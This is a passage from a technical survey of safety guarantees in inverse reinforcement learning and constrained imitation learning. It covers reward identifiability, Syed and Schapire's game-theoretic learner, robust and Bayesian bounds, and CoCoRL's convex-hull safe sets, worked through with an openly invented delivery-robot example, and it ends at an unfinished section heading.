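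At β = 1, the value the expert used, this is 75%. Halving the bonus to make the policy more decisive raises it to 90%, and removing the bonus raises it to 100%. Both resulting policies break the limit, even though the reward is unchanged.

The reward class must also be able to represent the effect of the limits. If corridor time is not among the features, no weights can represent a penalty on it, and the learner may fail to reproduce the expert even in the original building. With finite data, the learner matches an estimate of the expert's behaviour. If the expert in the coin-flip example happens to take action 1 in 52% of the recorded choices, the learner will also take it 52% of the time and exceed the threshold by 0.02.

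An entropy bonus cannot guarantee that the policy never reaches a bad state when a forbidden action is available. With the bonus, the optimal policy gives every available action some positive probability, however bad its reward. If one action in a reachable state leads directly to a bad state, some runs will end there.

### Which rewards carry over

With the right entropy bonus and no active limits, demonstrations determine the reward up to potential shaping. This means giving each state s a number η(s) and adding to the reward for action a

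η(s) − γ E[η(s′) | s, a]

where s′ is the next state. The second part of each addition cancels the first part of the next one, so over a whole run only the expected value of η at the start remains. No policy can affect that, so shaping never changes which policy is best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions. There, the reward is also undetermined on events that have probability zero under the optimal policy.

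Shaping is harmless only in the environment that produced the demonstrations. The expectation in the formula depends on the transition probabilities. If these change while the inferred reward stays fixed, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and different behaviour can become optimal.

An active safety limit makes the reward more ambiguous. The learner can add any non-negative multiple of the active cost to a reward that fits the demonstrations, and the expert's behaviour will still be optimal under the limit. In the example with the 75% limit, any advantage of at least 1.10 for the second action fits, and the true advantage is 2. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with an entropy bonus, the inferred rewards carry over to all nearby transition laws and all thresholds only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant.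 Demonstrations from one expert never do so if there are several states and the learner allows every possible reward function.

Restricting the reward class can solve this. The same paper gives a test, which a class passes if no nonzero reward in it equals a combination of shaping terms and safety costs. In a grid of 36 cells with two restricted zones, policies optimized for rewards from a class that passed lost almost no reward after the experimenters lifted the limits. Policies optimized for rewards inferred as if there were no limits lost 0.29 or 0.59 per step, depending on the features, where the best cells gave a reward of 0.5. However, the test requires the transition law and the cost functions, so it is of little use for certifying safety when the costs are unknown. A learner that knows the costs and thresholds can impose them directly.

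Observing experts under several transition laws also narrows the set of possible rewards, because each law leaves different shaping terms undetermined. If two experts' policies are known perfectly, a condition on the rank of a matrix guarantees that they determine the reward up to a constant. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this condition can be misleading when the data are finite. In its two-state example, the experts earn a reward only in the second state, and actions have almost no effect on the next state under either training law. The experts' reward with its sign reversed then explains both policies almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds.

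They then move to an environment where the agent can choose to stay in the second state. The paper doesn't report how often the agent would leave that state, but I calculate from its settings that the expert would leave about 34% of the time and an agent with the reversed reward about 64%. If the rewarded state were a safe parking bay, a robot trained on the inferred reward would learn to leave it.

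Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with principal angles, which measure how much two sets of shaping terms differ in direction. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits both experts well transfers to any transition law, with an error that depends on how well it fits. A reward learned from a single expert can transfer only to small changes in the transition law.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still poorly estimated. After n rounds, the worst loss of reward across those environments shrinks roughly as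 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In environments outside the set, some error may remain no matter how much data the learner collects. They report needing up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against.

These guarantees assume that the expert has the same reward everywhere and, in Villin and colleagues' case, that the learner knows the size of the entropy bonus. A safety limit would undermine the first assumption, though neither paper studies such limits. If a new building offered two units of progress for each extra unit of corridor time, the penalty on corridor time needed to enforce the limit under the weights (0.8, −0.2) would rise from 0.6 to 1.4. To a learner unaware of the limit, the same expert would seem to dislike corridors much more in the new building. Both papers add an error term for experts who are not quite optimal, but that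 term bounds lost reward and does not bound cost.

Inferring a constraint instead of a penalty does not entirely avoid the dependence on dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods for learning constraints tend to find the states from which failure is unavoidable (the backward reachable tube) instead of the failures themselves. A constraint learned from a nimble robot would let a robot with worse brakes get too close to a wall, because the second robot has more such states. The paper suggests learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. This should come closer to the true failures, but a new robot would still have to work out how early to brake.

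## What is guaranteed when the learner tries to do better than the expert?

A policy that matches an expert also copies the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that Abbeel and Ng's learner does neither much better nor much worse than the expert. They look for a policy that is never much worse than the expert's and may be far better. Finding one requires some advance knowledge of the reward, and its safety depends on that knowledge.

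### A game against the reward

Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. Features now range from −1 to 1, and the designer negates the bad ones, so the true weights are all non-negative. Syed and Schapire scale these weights to add up to 1. For the delivery robot, the features become progress and negated corridor time.

The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses a mixture policy ψ, the opponent chooses the weights, and the learner's score is its reward minus the expert's:

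v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E)

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert. The learner therefore tries to maximize its smallest advantage over the expert across the features.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the opponent had to choose the weights first. The learner could then play an optimal policy for those weights, which earns at least as much as the expert.

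Suppose the robot learns from expert A, at (6, 1.5), and can again mix only the parked policy (0, 0), the detour (5, 0) and the hurrying policy (9, 4). Its best choice is to hurry on 31.25% of runs and take the detour on the rest. This gives a progress of 6.25 and a corridor time of 1.25, so the robot beats A by 0.25 on both features and v* is 0.25. (The robot calculations in this section are invented, as before.)

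### Finding the policy

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many to list. Syed and Schapire solve it with multiplicative weights, a method that Freund and Schapire developed for very large games. Each feature starts with the same weight, and the algorithm repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. Compute an optimal policy for the current weights, scaled to add up to 1.
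2. Compute that policy's feature expectations.
3. Shrink every feature's weight, and shrink it more where the policy compared better with the expert.

The result is a mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability. In the robot's case, a round of hurrying does better than A on progress but worse on corridor time, so the weight moves towards corridor time. After enough of these rounds, the detour becomes optimal, and the weight moves back towards progress.

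The proof combines two facts. In each round, the policy beats the expert by at least v* under that round's weights, because the best reply to any weights does so. Averaged over all the rounds, the changing weights also serve the opponent almost as well as the best single feature would have, with a gap that shrinks like √(ln k/T). Even on its worst feature, the mixture's advantage over the expert is therefore at least v* minus a small error. With enough demonstrations and rounds, the guarantee is that, with high probability,

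w·μ(ψ) ≥ w·μ_E + v* − ε

for every allowed w. Unlike the matching guarantee, it has no upper limit. As with Abbeel and Ng's list of policies, at least one single policy in the mixture also meets it, but which one depends on w.

The number of rounds grows with ln k, where Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. Putting γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3 into the explicit constants of both proofs gives these worst cases:

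| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 | 31,000 |
| 15 | 162,000 | 122,000 |
| 100 | 1,291,000 | 207,000 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Syed and Schapire because their ε must also cover the error in estimating the expert's feature expectations. Even so, the savings begin only at about a dozen features.

### The driving test

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a car simulator resembling Abbeel and Ng's, using three features that marked speed as good and both collisions and leaving the road as bad. They compared it with the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on two experts, one that drove at top speed and ignored collisions, and another that drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

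| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

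The last row comes from setting μ_E to zero, so that the learner maximises its worst-case reward without reference to anyone.

Oddly, the learner drove more safely after watching the bad expert than after watching the fast one. This is probably because the fast expert had the highest possible score for speed, so any learner that slowed down to avoid cars would have scored lower than the expert on that feature. The fast expert's speed score also makes v* zero, so the theorem did not guarantee the drop in collisions from 1.1 to 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) offers an explanation for the drop. Under certain conditions on the game, multiplicative weights finds a policy that also takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes, so it can improve on features other than the worst one.

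### Which costs the guarantee limits

Syed and Schapire do not discuss costs or thresholds, but a bound on cost follows from their guarantee. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of features that the designer has marked as bad, with non-negative weights that add up to B. Minus the cost, divided by B, is then one of the allowed rewards. Applying the guarantee to it gives

J(ψ) ≤ J(π_E) − B(v* − ε)

The learned policy is safe in expectation if Bε ≤ m + Bv*, where m is the expert's margin. Matching gives a similar condition without v* (and with B as the length of the cost weights). For the robot, whose cost is corridor time, B = 1 and the threshold is 2:

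| Expert | v* | Exact solution of the game | Highest corridor time if ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | Progress 6.25, corridor 1.25 | 1.55 |
| B | 0.2 | Corridor 0, progress 2.2 to 5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | Progress 7, corridor 2 | 2.3 |

Matching A to within 0.3 allowed a corridor time of up to 1.8. More importantly, the learner can compute v* but not the margin. If ε is at most v*, the policy's cost is no higher than the expert's, so the policy is safe whenever the expert is. For A, an ε of 0.25 would be small enough.

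This avoids the problem of the unknown margin only when the expert leaves room for improvement. Suppose that an expert maximizes an allowed reward within the limits, and that the limits concern features marked as bad. By the Lagrange multiplier argument, the expert is also optimal without limits for that reward plus a penalty on the costs, which after rescaling is another allowed reward. No policy can beat the expert under this second reward, so v* is zero and, as with matching, the learner has no margin when the expert is this skilled.

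The bound doesn't cover costs that rise with a feature marked as good. Suppose the building also has a hidden limit of 3 on progress. Expert B, with a progress of 2, respects it. But every round's weights give progress some positive reward, so the algorithm never chooses the parked policy, and the learned mixture has a progress of at least 5. It breaks the limit while satisfying the guarantee, and a smaller ε would not help. Similarly, if the law in the driving test had allowed only slow speeds, the learner would have broken it even though the bad expert would have obeyed it.

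Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the designer is unsure whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. If every feature appears with both signs, along with one feature that is always zero, the allowed rewards are the same as in Abbeel and Ng's setting. The opponent can now penalize any difference from the expert in either direction, so v* is zero and the learner's best option is to match the expert exactly. The guarantee keeps each feature expectation within ε of the expert's. Whatever the signs of the cost weights, the learner's cost can exceed the expert's by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

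The designer can make this choice separately for each feature. If the designer includes progress with both signs but marks corridor time only as bad, a robot learning from A must keep its progress near 6 but may reduce its corridor time to 1 by hurrying on a quarter of runs. To choose safely, the designer must consider whether more of each feature could ever break a limit, even if more is usually welcome. Knowing the signs can also enlarge a safe set built from several experts.

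### The worst reward that fits the expert

The opponent in Syed and Schapire's game can choose rewards under which the expert's behaviour would make no sense. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, rule these out. They allow each weight to be anywhere between −1 and 1, but keep only the rewards under which the expert comes within a chosen slack d of the best possible policy:

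w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(π) − d for every policy π

Their learner then follows the maximin policy, which maximises its own reward under the worst of the remaining weights. They use "safe" to mean robust to a misspecified reward, and they set no thresholds.

One example has two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With a slack of 25, meaning the expert may fall up to 25 short of the best route, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, since it falls only 20 short under the second. Apprenticeship learning returns the top route, because the bottom one does worse than the expert under the first reward. Maximin selects the bottom route, which raises the worst case from 70 to 90 but loses the guarantee of doing as well as the expert.

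Huang and colleagues prove that an exact maximin policy can be found in polynomial time, given a solver that finds optimal policies in polynomial time. That proof uses the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice. Their faster alternative, follow-the-perturbed-leader, makes two choices in each round. It computes an optimal policy for the sum of all past weights plus some random noise, and it finds the consistent weights that are worst for the sum of all past feature expectations plus noise. The final policy is an equal mixture of all the rounds. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − 2p, its worst-case reward is within

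k²(6 + 4√ln(1/p)) / √T

of the best possible. The constants in the proof seem to assume that no feature expectation exceeds 1, so the robot's would need dividing by 10. An error of 0.3 on its original scale, with 95% confidence, would then take about 3.3 million rounds. In practice, on a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325.

Under this definition, the zero reward always fits, and with any positive slack, so do small enough weights in every direction. Any policy with nonzero feature expectations therefore has a negative reward under some consistent weights. If the robot can stay parked at (0, 0), parking is the only maximin policy, whatever the expert did. The paper does not mention this awkward consequence. The learner needs further knowledge to do anything useful, and the method accepts extra linear constraints on the weights.

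Suppose the robot's designer knows that progress is good, that corridor time is bad and that the absolute weights add up to 1. Expert C earns 5.2 under the true weights (0.8, −0.2), but the hurrying policy earns 6.4, so the slack must be at least 1.2 to include the true reward. A slack of 1.2 allows every progress weight from 0.2 to 0.8. The maximin policy is then the detour, which never enters the corridor and earns at least 1 under all these weights. Under the true weights it earns 4, less than the expert's 5.2.

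A slack of 1 would have excluded the true reward, so the guarantee would not have held. The same can happen with any expert who gives up reward to respect a limit. Huang and colleagues assume that the expert is nearly optimal, but an expert under a tight limit can be far from optimal for the task's reward alone. The designer would have to know roughly how much reward the expert gives up before choosing d.

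The detour's safety also depends on whether the designer marked corridor time as bad. In the two-route example, the expert might avoid the bottom route because of a noise limit near a school. If the features leave out noise, neither reward penalises it, and the maximin learner drives past the school. The learner has to hedge against a noise penalty if noise is a feature with an unknown weight, because the expert's choice is consistent with such a penalty.

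Huang and colleagues tested this kind of hedging by having an expert demonstrate on a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, then having the learner reach a goal on a 50 by 50 grid that added a fifth type. In 100 runs, the maximin policy never crossed the new terrain, whereas a baseline that assigned it a random reward sometimes did. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maximin policy kept further away from the new terrain but still had a small chance of entering it.

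In a second test, a cart had to balance a pole on a track with two unfamiliar blocks. The learner first watched an expert who had experience only with the blue block, which carried a penalty, and it avoided both blocks. After it also watched an expert who had experience with the yellow block, which carried a bonus, it moved more freely on the yellow side. The learner used Q-learning, an approximate solver, so the exact theorem does not apply to this result.

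### Bounds from likely rewards

Worst-case methods can give great weight to very improbable rewards. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a robot that refuses to cross a patch of red flooring because it could be lava. A Bayesian learner instead assigns each reward a probability. It starts with a prior, its beliefs before seeing any demonstrations, and updates this to a posterior from the demonstrations.

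Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to assess a policy that someone has already chosen. They bound its policy loss, which is how much less it earns than the best policy for the expert's true reward. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior.
2. For each sample, compute the policy's loss.
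3. Sort the losses.
4. Report a loss high enough in the list to exceed the α-quantile with confidence 1 − δ.

The α-quantile of the loss is called its value at risk. The sampling settings in Brown and Niekum's grid experiments give 495 rewards. With α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 478th smallest loss, slightly above the 471st, which would estimate the quantile directly. This α means that at least 95% of the posterior probability should lie on rewards under which the loss is below the bound, while δ gives 95% confidence that enough samples were drawn to establish this.

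The posterior depends on a model of the expert. Brown and Niekum assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(cQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The expert acts at random when c is zero and approaches optimal behavior as c grows. They also assume a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values add up to 1.

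They tested the bound on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. For comparison, they turned Syed and Schapire's theorem on the number of demonstrations into a bound on the loss. The table shows how far each bound exceeded the true loss on average:

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Share of bounds that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
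| 0.99 value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| From Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

With these features and γ = 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bounds in the last row are uninformative. Brown and Niekum calculate that the older theorem would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.95 bound they obtained from one demonstration. But they drew the true weights at random from the same kind of distribution that the learner used as its prior, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

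When the expert took a random action 20% of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At c = 50, the learner treated the expert's mistakes as deliberate, and the bounds often fell below the true loss. Brown and Niekum leave open how to choose c for a particular expert.

In a driving simulator, they ranked three policies after a single collision-free demonstration of 100 steps. They compared their bound with the largest gap between the policy's and the expert's feature expectations, which bounds the loss under the worst possible weights if the expert is optimal:

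| Policy | Collisions | Largest feature gap | 0.95 value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature gap ranks the policy that never hit a car as the worst of the three policies, because it used the lanes differently from the demonstrator. The Bayesian bound ranks all three correctly, because the demonstrator kept steering around cars, which makes rewards that penalise collisions much more likely.

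A correct bound on policy loss does not necessarily limit a cost. Suppose that after demonstrations from expert C, the robot's posterior for the weight on progress is uniform between 0.45 and 0.55, and the remaining weight penalizes corridor time. The 0.95 value at risk is then 0.36 for both the detour and the hurrying policy, although only the detour is safe. As in the earlier examples of ties, a small loss is not evidence that a policy is safe. Brown and Niekum note that their method accepts any loss that depends on a reward and a policy, but a bound on cost would also need a posterior over costs and thresholds.

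### Choosing a policy from the posterior

Finding the policy with the best value at risk is computationally hard (NP-hard), and the quantile ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik therefore use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average reward over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. Their method maximises

λ · (expected reward) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

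where the user picks λ between 0 and 1. With finitely many states and actions and known dynamics, this is a linear program that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A variant scores each policy relative to the expert's reward, as Syed and Schapire do. Brown and colleagues report that their method achieved better expected reward and robustness than the earlier algorithms they tested. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

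Suppose the robot gives a 90% probability to the weights (0.8, −0.2) and 10% to (0.2, −0.8), and sets α to 0.9. The detour has an expected reward of 3.7 and a CVaR of 1, while the hurrying policy has 5.62 and −1.4. The method picks the detour if λ is below about 0.56 and the hurrying policy if it is above. Whether the robot breaks the corridor limit therefore depends on the user's attitude to risk, and the method doesn't use the threshold of 2.

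A learner can also use the bounds to decide when to ask for help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's value at risk to choose which demonstrations to request, and *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses value-at-risk bounds to judge whether the learner has seen enough demonstrations.

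### Learning from correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) revisits Syed and Schapire's idea for questions with many acceptable answers. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and must answer new questions correctly. The motivating example is fine-tuning language models on expert answers, where a mathematics problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ only in wording.

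Suppose the true reward marks each answer right or wrong and belongs to a known finite class, and nothing is assumed about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. Fitting the demonstrations by maximum likelihood can then fail. For example, one candidate reward might accept only the answer 0, and another might accept both 0 and 1. If the first is true, every demonstration is 0, which fits both candidates. A maximum-likelihood learner that may use any policy correct under some candidate could then wrongly answer 1 to every new question.

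Joshi and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate reward a weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer with the largest total weight of candidates that accept it. When it then sees the demonstrator's answer, it

- removes every candidate that rejects the demonstrator's answer;
- doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

With N candidate rewards, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, even though nobody tells it whether its own answers were right. The candidates' total weight never grows, because those that accept the learner's answer have at least as much combined weight as those that accept the demonstrator's. The true reward's weight doubles with every mistake and can't exceed the total, which is at most N. With a million candidates, the learner therefore makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it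 answers.

Syed and Schapire's method covers this problem if each candidate reward is treated as a feature. In their analysis, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε². Joshi and colleagues improve this to 1/ε when the demonstrators are always correct. A gentler version of the update handles demonstrators who sometimes err, with a rate that approaches 1/ε² as they get worse. The algorithm isn't yet practical for large models because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate.

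The guarantee covers every reward in the class but no others. If the answers are computer programs and every candidate reward checks only the output, all of them accept a program that gives the right output and then deletes the user's files. The learner could write such a program even if no demonstrator did. A learner that reproduced the demonstrators' distribution of answers would avoid this, but Joshi and colleagues prove that their assumption doesn't always make this possible. For example, if the class contains only one reward, and it accepts every answer, the learner is always correct without any demonstrations, but if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to learn which answers the demonstrator would choose.

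## How does a safe set built from several experts work?

The methods so far learn from one expert at a time. When several experts respect the same limits, any weighted average of their feature expectations respects those limits too. Lindner and colleagues built a method on this fact, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). It has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull of the experts' feature expectations.
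2. Describe the hull by a list of costs and thresholds.
3. Give this list and the new task's reward to a standard solver for constrained decision processes.

The safe set consists of every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull. Learning requires a reward for the new task, but it does not require knowing or inferring the experts' goals.

### Why averages of safe policies are safe

Suppose that π₁ and π₂ are safe in expectation and that the feature expectations of a third policy π are λμ(π₁) + (1−λ)μ(π₂), for some λ between 0 and 1. If the j-th cost is bⱼ·φ and its threshold is ξⱼ, then

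Jⱼ(π) = bⱼ·μ(π) = λJⱼ(π₁) + (1−λ)Jⱼ(π₂) ≤ λξⱼ + (1−λ)ξⱼ = ξⱼ

so π is safe in expectation as well. The feature expectations of safe policies therefore form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Adding the experts one at a time extends the argument to the entire hull.

The proof holds for any cost weights, any thresholds and any number of costs, so the learner can use it without knowing them. It assumes that the costs are linear in the features and that every expert is safe. If one of the robot's drivers had hurried, at (9, 4), the hull would include policies that spend twice the permitted time in the corridor.

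With a single expert, the hull is a single point and the method reduces to exact feature matching. Adding experts lets the learner choose among the points in their hull. If a policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts', its margin is the same weighted average of their margins. The bound for inexact matching also applies, so a policy within ε of the hull exceeds each threshold by at most Bε, where B bounds the length of the cost weights. Errors in estimating the experts' feature expectations have a similar effect, which the next section covers.

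The experts don't have to perform well. Suppose again that the delivery robot can only park at (0, 0), take the detour at (5, 0), hurry at (9, 4) or mix these. (The robot calculations in this section are not in the papers.) With a limit of 2 on corridor time, the safe feature expectations fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (7, 2) and (4.5, 2). The feature expectations of experts A and B lie strictly inside this region, so for any nonzero reward weights, some safe policy would get more reward than either of them. They still help the learner, because without them the hull would contain only expert C.

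### The hull of A, B and C

The three experts are at (6, 1.5), (2, 0.2) and (7, 2), and their hull is a triangle. Each edge gives one inequality that every point in the triangle satisfies. Writing p for progress and c for corridor time, we can test two candidate policies:

| Edge | Inequality | Left side at (4, 0.85) | Left side at (5, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.325p − c ≤ 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
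| B to C | c − 0.36p ≤ −0.52 | −0.59 | −0.80 |
| A to C | 0.5p − c ≤ 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 |

The point (4, 0.85) is the midpoint of A and B. It satisfies all three inequalities, so any policy with those feature expectations has a certificate. The point's margin is 1.15, the average of A's 0.5 and B's 1.8.

The point (5, 1.0) has a corridor time of only half the limit, but it fails the first inequality because that time is too low. At a progress of 5, the triangle only includes corridor times from 1.175 to 1.28. The robot could achieve (5, 1.0) by hurrying on 25% of runs, taking the detour on 55% and parking on 20%, but no average of the three experts gives that point. The triangle has an area of 0.35, while the region of safe feature expectations has an area of 7.5, so the learner can certify less than 5% of the safe region.

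### Using the hull for a new task

The flat sides of a hull are called its facets, which in two dimensions are its edges. The same construction works with any number of features. A hull of finitely many points is the set of x satisfying Ax ≤ b for some matrix A and vector b. Each row Aⱼ gives a cost Aⱼ·φ(s, a), and the matching entry bⱼ gives its threshold. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any reward, solving the constrained problem with these costs is equivalent to finding the best policy in the safe set. The inferred costs need not resemble the true ones. For example, the robot has a single limit, on corridor time, but its triangle gives three constraints that each combine corridor time with progress.

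This avoids the failures of inferred penalties described earlier. In the coin-flip example, the hull is the single point (0.5, 0.5), so the solver must return a policy that flips the coin, whatever reward the new task has. The solver computes new penalties for each task instead of reusing a fixed one.

If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the same features, the best point in the hull is always at a corner, so one of the experts is as good as anything in the safe set. With weights (0.8, −0.2), the robot can copy C. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that, in this case, an ideal imitator that stores every expert's behavior and picks the best would do equally well, provided the environment stays the same.

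The hull is more useful when the reward depends on something that doesn't affect the costs. Suppose the robot's new job is to water plants in the lobby, which no expert has done, and watering affects neither progress nor corridor time. The solver can search for the policy that waters the most plants among all those whose feature expectations lie in the triangle. That policy may visit places where no expert has been.

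Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay earlier behaviour, so it cannot meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task. How far this is true depends on the features. If there is one feature for every state-action pair, a policy in the safe set must visit each pair exactly as often as some mixture of the experts does, so it can't water plants if no expert did. With only a few features, many different policies have the same feature expectations, and the learner can choose among them, but this requires the stronger assumption that the costs depend only on those features.

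Using every state-action pair as a feature does have an advantage that neither paper mentions. If no expert takes a particular action in a particular state, the feature expectation for that pair is zero for every expert. Any average of the experts' values is then also zero, so a policy in the safe set never takes that action in that state. As a result, the learner never reaches a bad state if the experts never do. This satisfies the strictest definition of safety, at least when the learner knows the experts' feature expectations exactly.

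### When there are many features

Lindner and colleagues find the facets with Quickhull, a standard algorithm for convex hulls. Quickhull requires points that vary in every dimension, but k experts can span at most k − 1 dimensions. If the hull is flat in some directions, the method projects the points onto the directions in which they vary, computes the hull there and converts the inequalities back to the original space. In the remaining directions the learner must match the experts, because they don't vary there and so give no evidence that any deviation is safe.

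The paper's implementation allows a small tolerance ε in each of these flat directions, but the paper says little about how this affects the guarantee. With m flat directions, the policy can be up to ε√m outside the hull, so by the earlier bound its cost can exceed a threshold by up to Bε√m. Exact safety would require setting the tolerance to zero or showing that the experts' margins cover this excess.

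Experts who behave alike create many nearly redundant facets, which can cause numerical errors. To avoid this, the implementation starts with one randomly chosen expert and repeatedly adds the expert farthest from the current hull, stopping when the remaining ones are all close to it. The resulting hull leaves out some safe policies, but the safety guarantee still holds because a hull of fewer experts always lies inside the hull of all of them.

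Computing facets still becomes impractical in high dimensions. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) give Quickhull's running time as on the order of N^⌊d/2⌋ for N points in d dimensions, which is 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 points and 20 features. They wanted to apply the same geometry to the internal activations of language models, which have far more dimensions, so they trained a fixed number of flat boundaries to separate examples labelled safe from those labelled unsafe.

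CoCoRL uses only safe demonstrations, and everything inside its hull is safe if the assumptions hold. Chen and colleagues also need unsafe examples, and they obtain a classifier without that guarantee. Its test accuracy ranged from about 84% to 91% across three models. The flat sides of CoCoRL's hull follow from having finitely many experts and linear costs, whereas Chen and colleagues justify flat sides with evidence that language models represent concepts as linear directions. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) examines whether flat boundaries are the best choice for such a classifier.

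### Why no larger set is certain to be safe

The demonstrations alone can't justify accepting (5, 1.0), even though rejecting it seems wasteful. Suppose the part of the building outside the corridor is a crowded ward, and the true rule limits the progress the robot can make without using the corridor. The rule might be 0.325p − c ≤ 0.45. Experts A, B and C all obey this rule and could have driven exactly the same way under it, but (5, 1.0) would be unsafe.

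Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the safe set, there are costs and thresholds under which that policy is unsafe while every expert is safe and optimal for some reward. The proof takes the inferred costs to be the true ones. So no learner can certify a larger set from the same information. Observing more runs by the same experts would not help, because the ambiguity remains even when their feature expectations are known exactly.

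A policy outside the hull may still be safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes CoCoRL as treating such policies as constraint-violating. That is accurate for the solver's inputs, but the demonstrations don't show whether these policies are safe. Most work on inferring constraints is less cautious. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* explains that different sets of constraints can fit the same demonstrations, and that the usual aim is to find the smallest set that makes the demonstrations most likely. A learner with this aim permits any behavior it has no reason to forbid, which can include policies that CoCoRL would exclude because the demonstrations don't show them to be safe.

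A little knowledge about the costs can make the safe set much larger. Suppose the designer knows that no cost has a negative weight, so more progress or more corridor time can never make a policy safer. The point (5, 1.0) is lower than expert A's (6, 1.5) on both features, so every possible cost is at most A's cost. Since A is safe, (5, 1.0) is safe too. In general, with non-negative weights b and a point x in the hull,

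μ(π) ≤ x in every feature implies b·μ(π) ≤ b·x ≤ ξ

The designer does not even need to know how progress affects the costs, only that more corridor time never lowers a cost. This is because the hull contains (5, 1.175), a mixture of A and B with the same progress and more corridor time.

If both weights are non-negative, expert C alone is enough to certify as safe any feature expectations with a progress of at most 7 and a corridor time of at most 2. This covers the robot's entire safe region, while the triangle covered less than 5% of it.

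Lindner and colleagues define every cost to be between 0 and 1 at each step, but the facets in their proof can have negative weights. For the robot, the definition rules out negative weights, because some steps involve progress alone and others involve corridor time alone. Yet the edge from A to B, for instance, gives a cost of −1 to a step spent standing still in the corridor. This conflict is harmless if the features count visits to every state-action pair. These visits always add up to 1/(1−γ), so we can add a constant to each cost, raise its threshold to match and rescale both without changing which policies are safe. With a small set of features like the robot's, the claim that no larger set is certain to be safe holds only if costs can be negative.

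### How many experts fill the safe set

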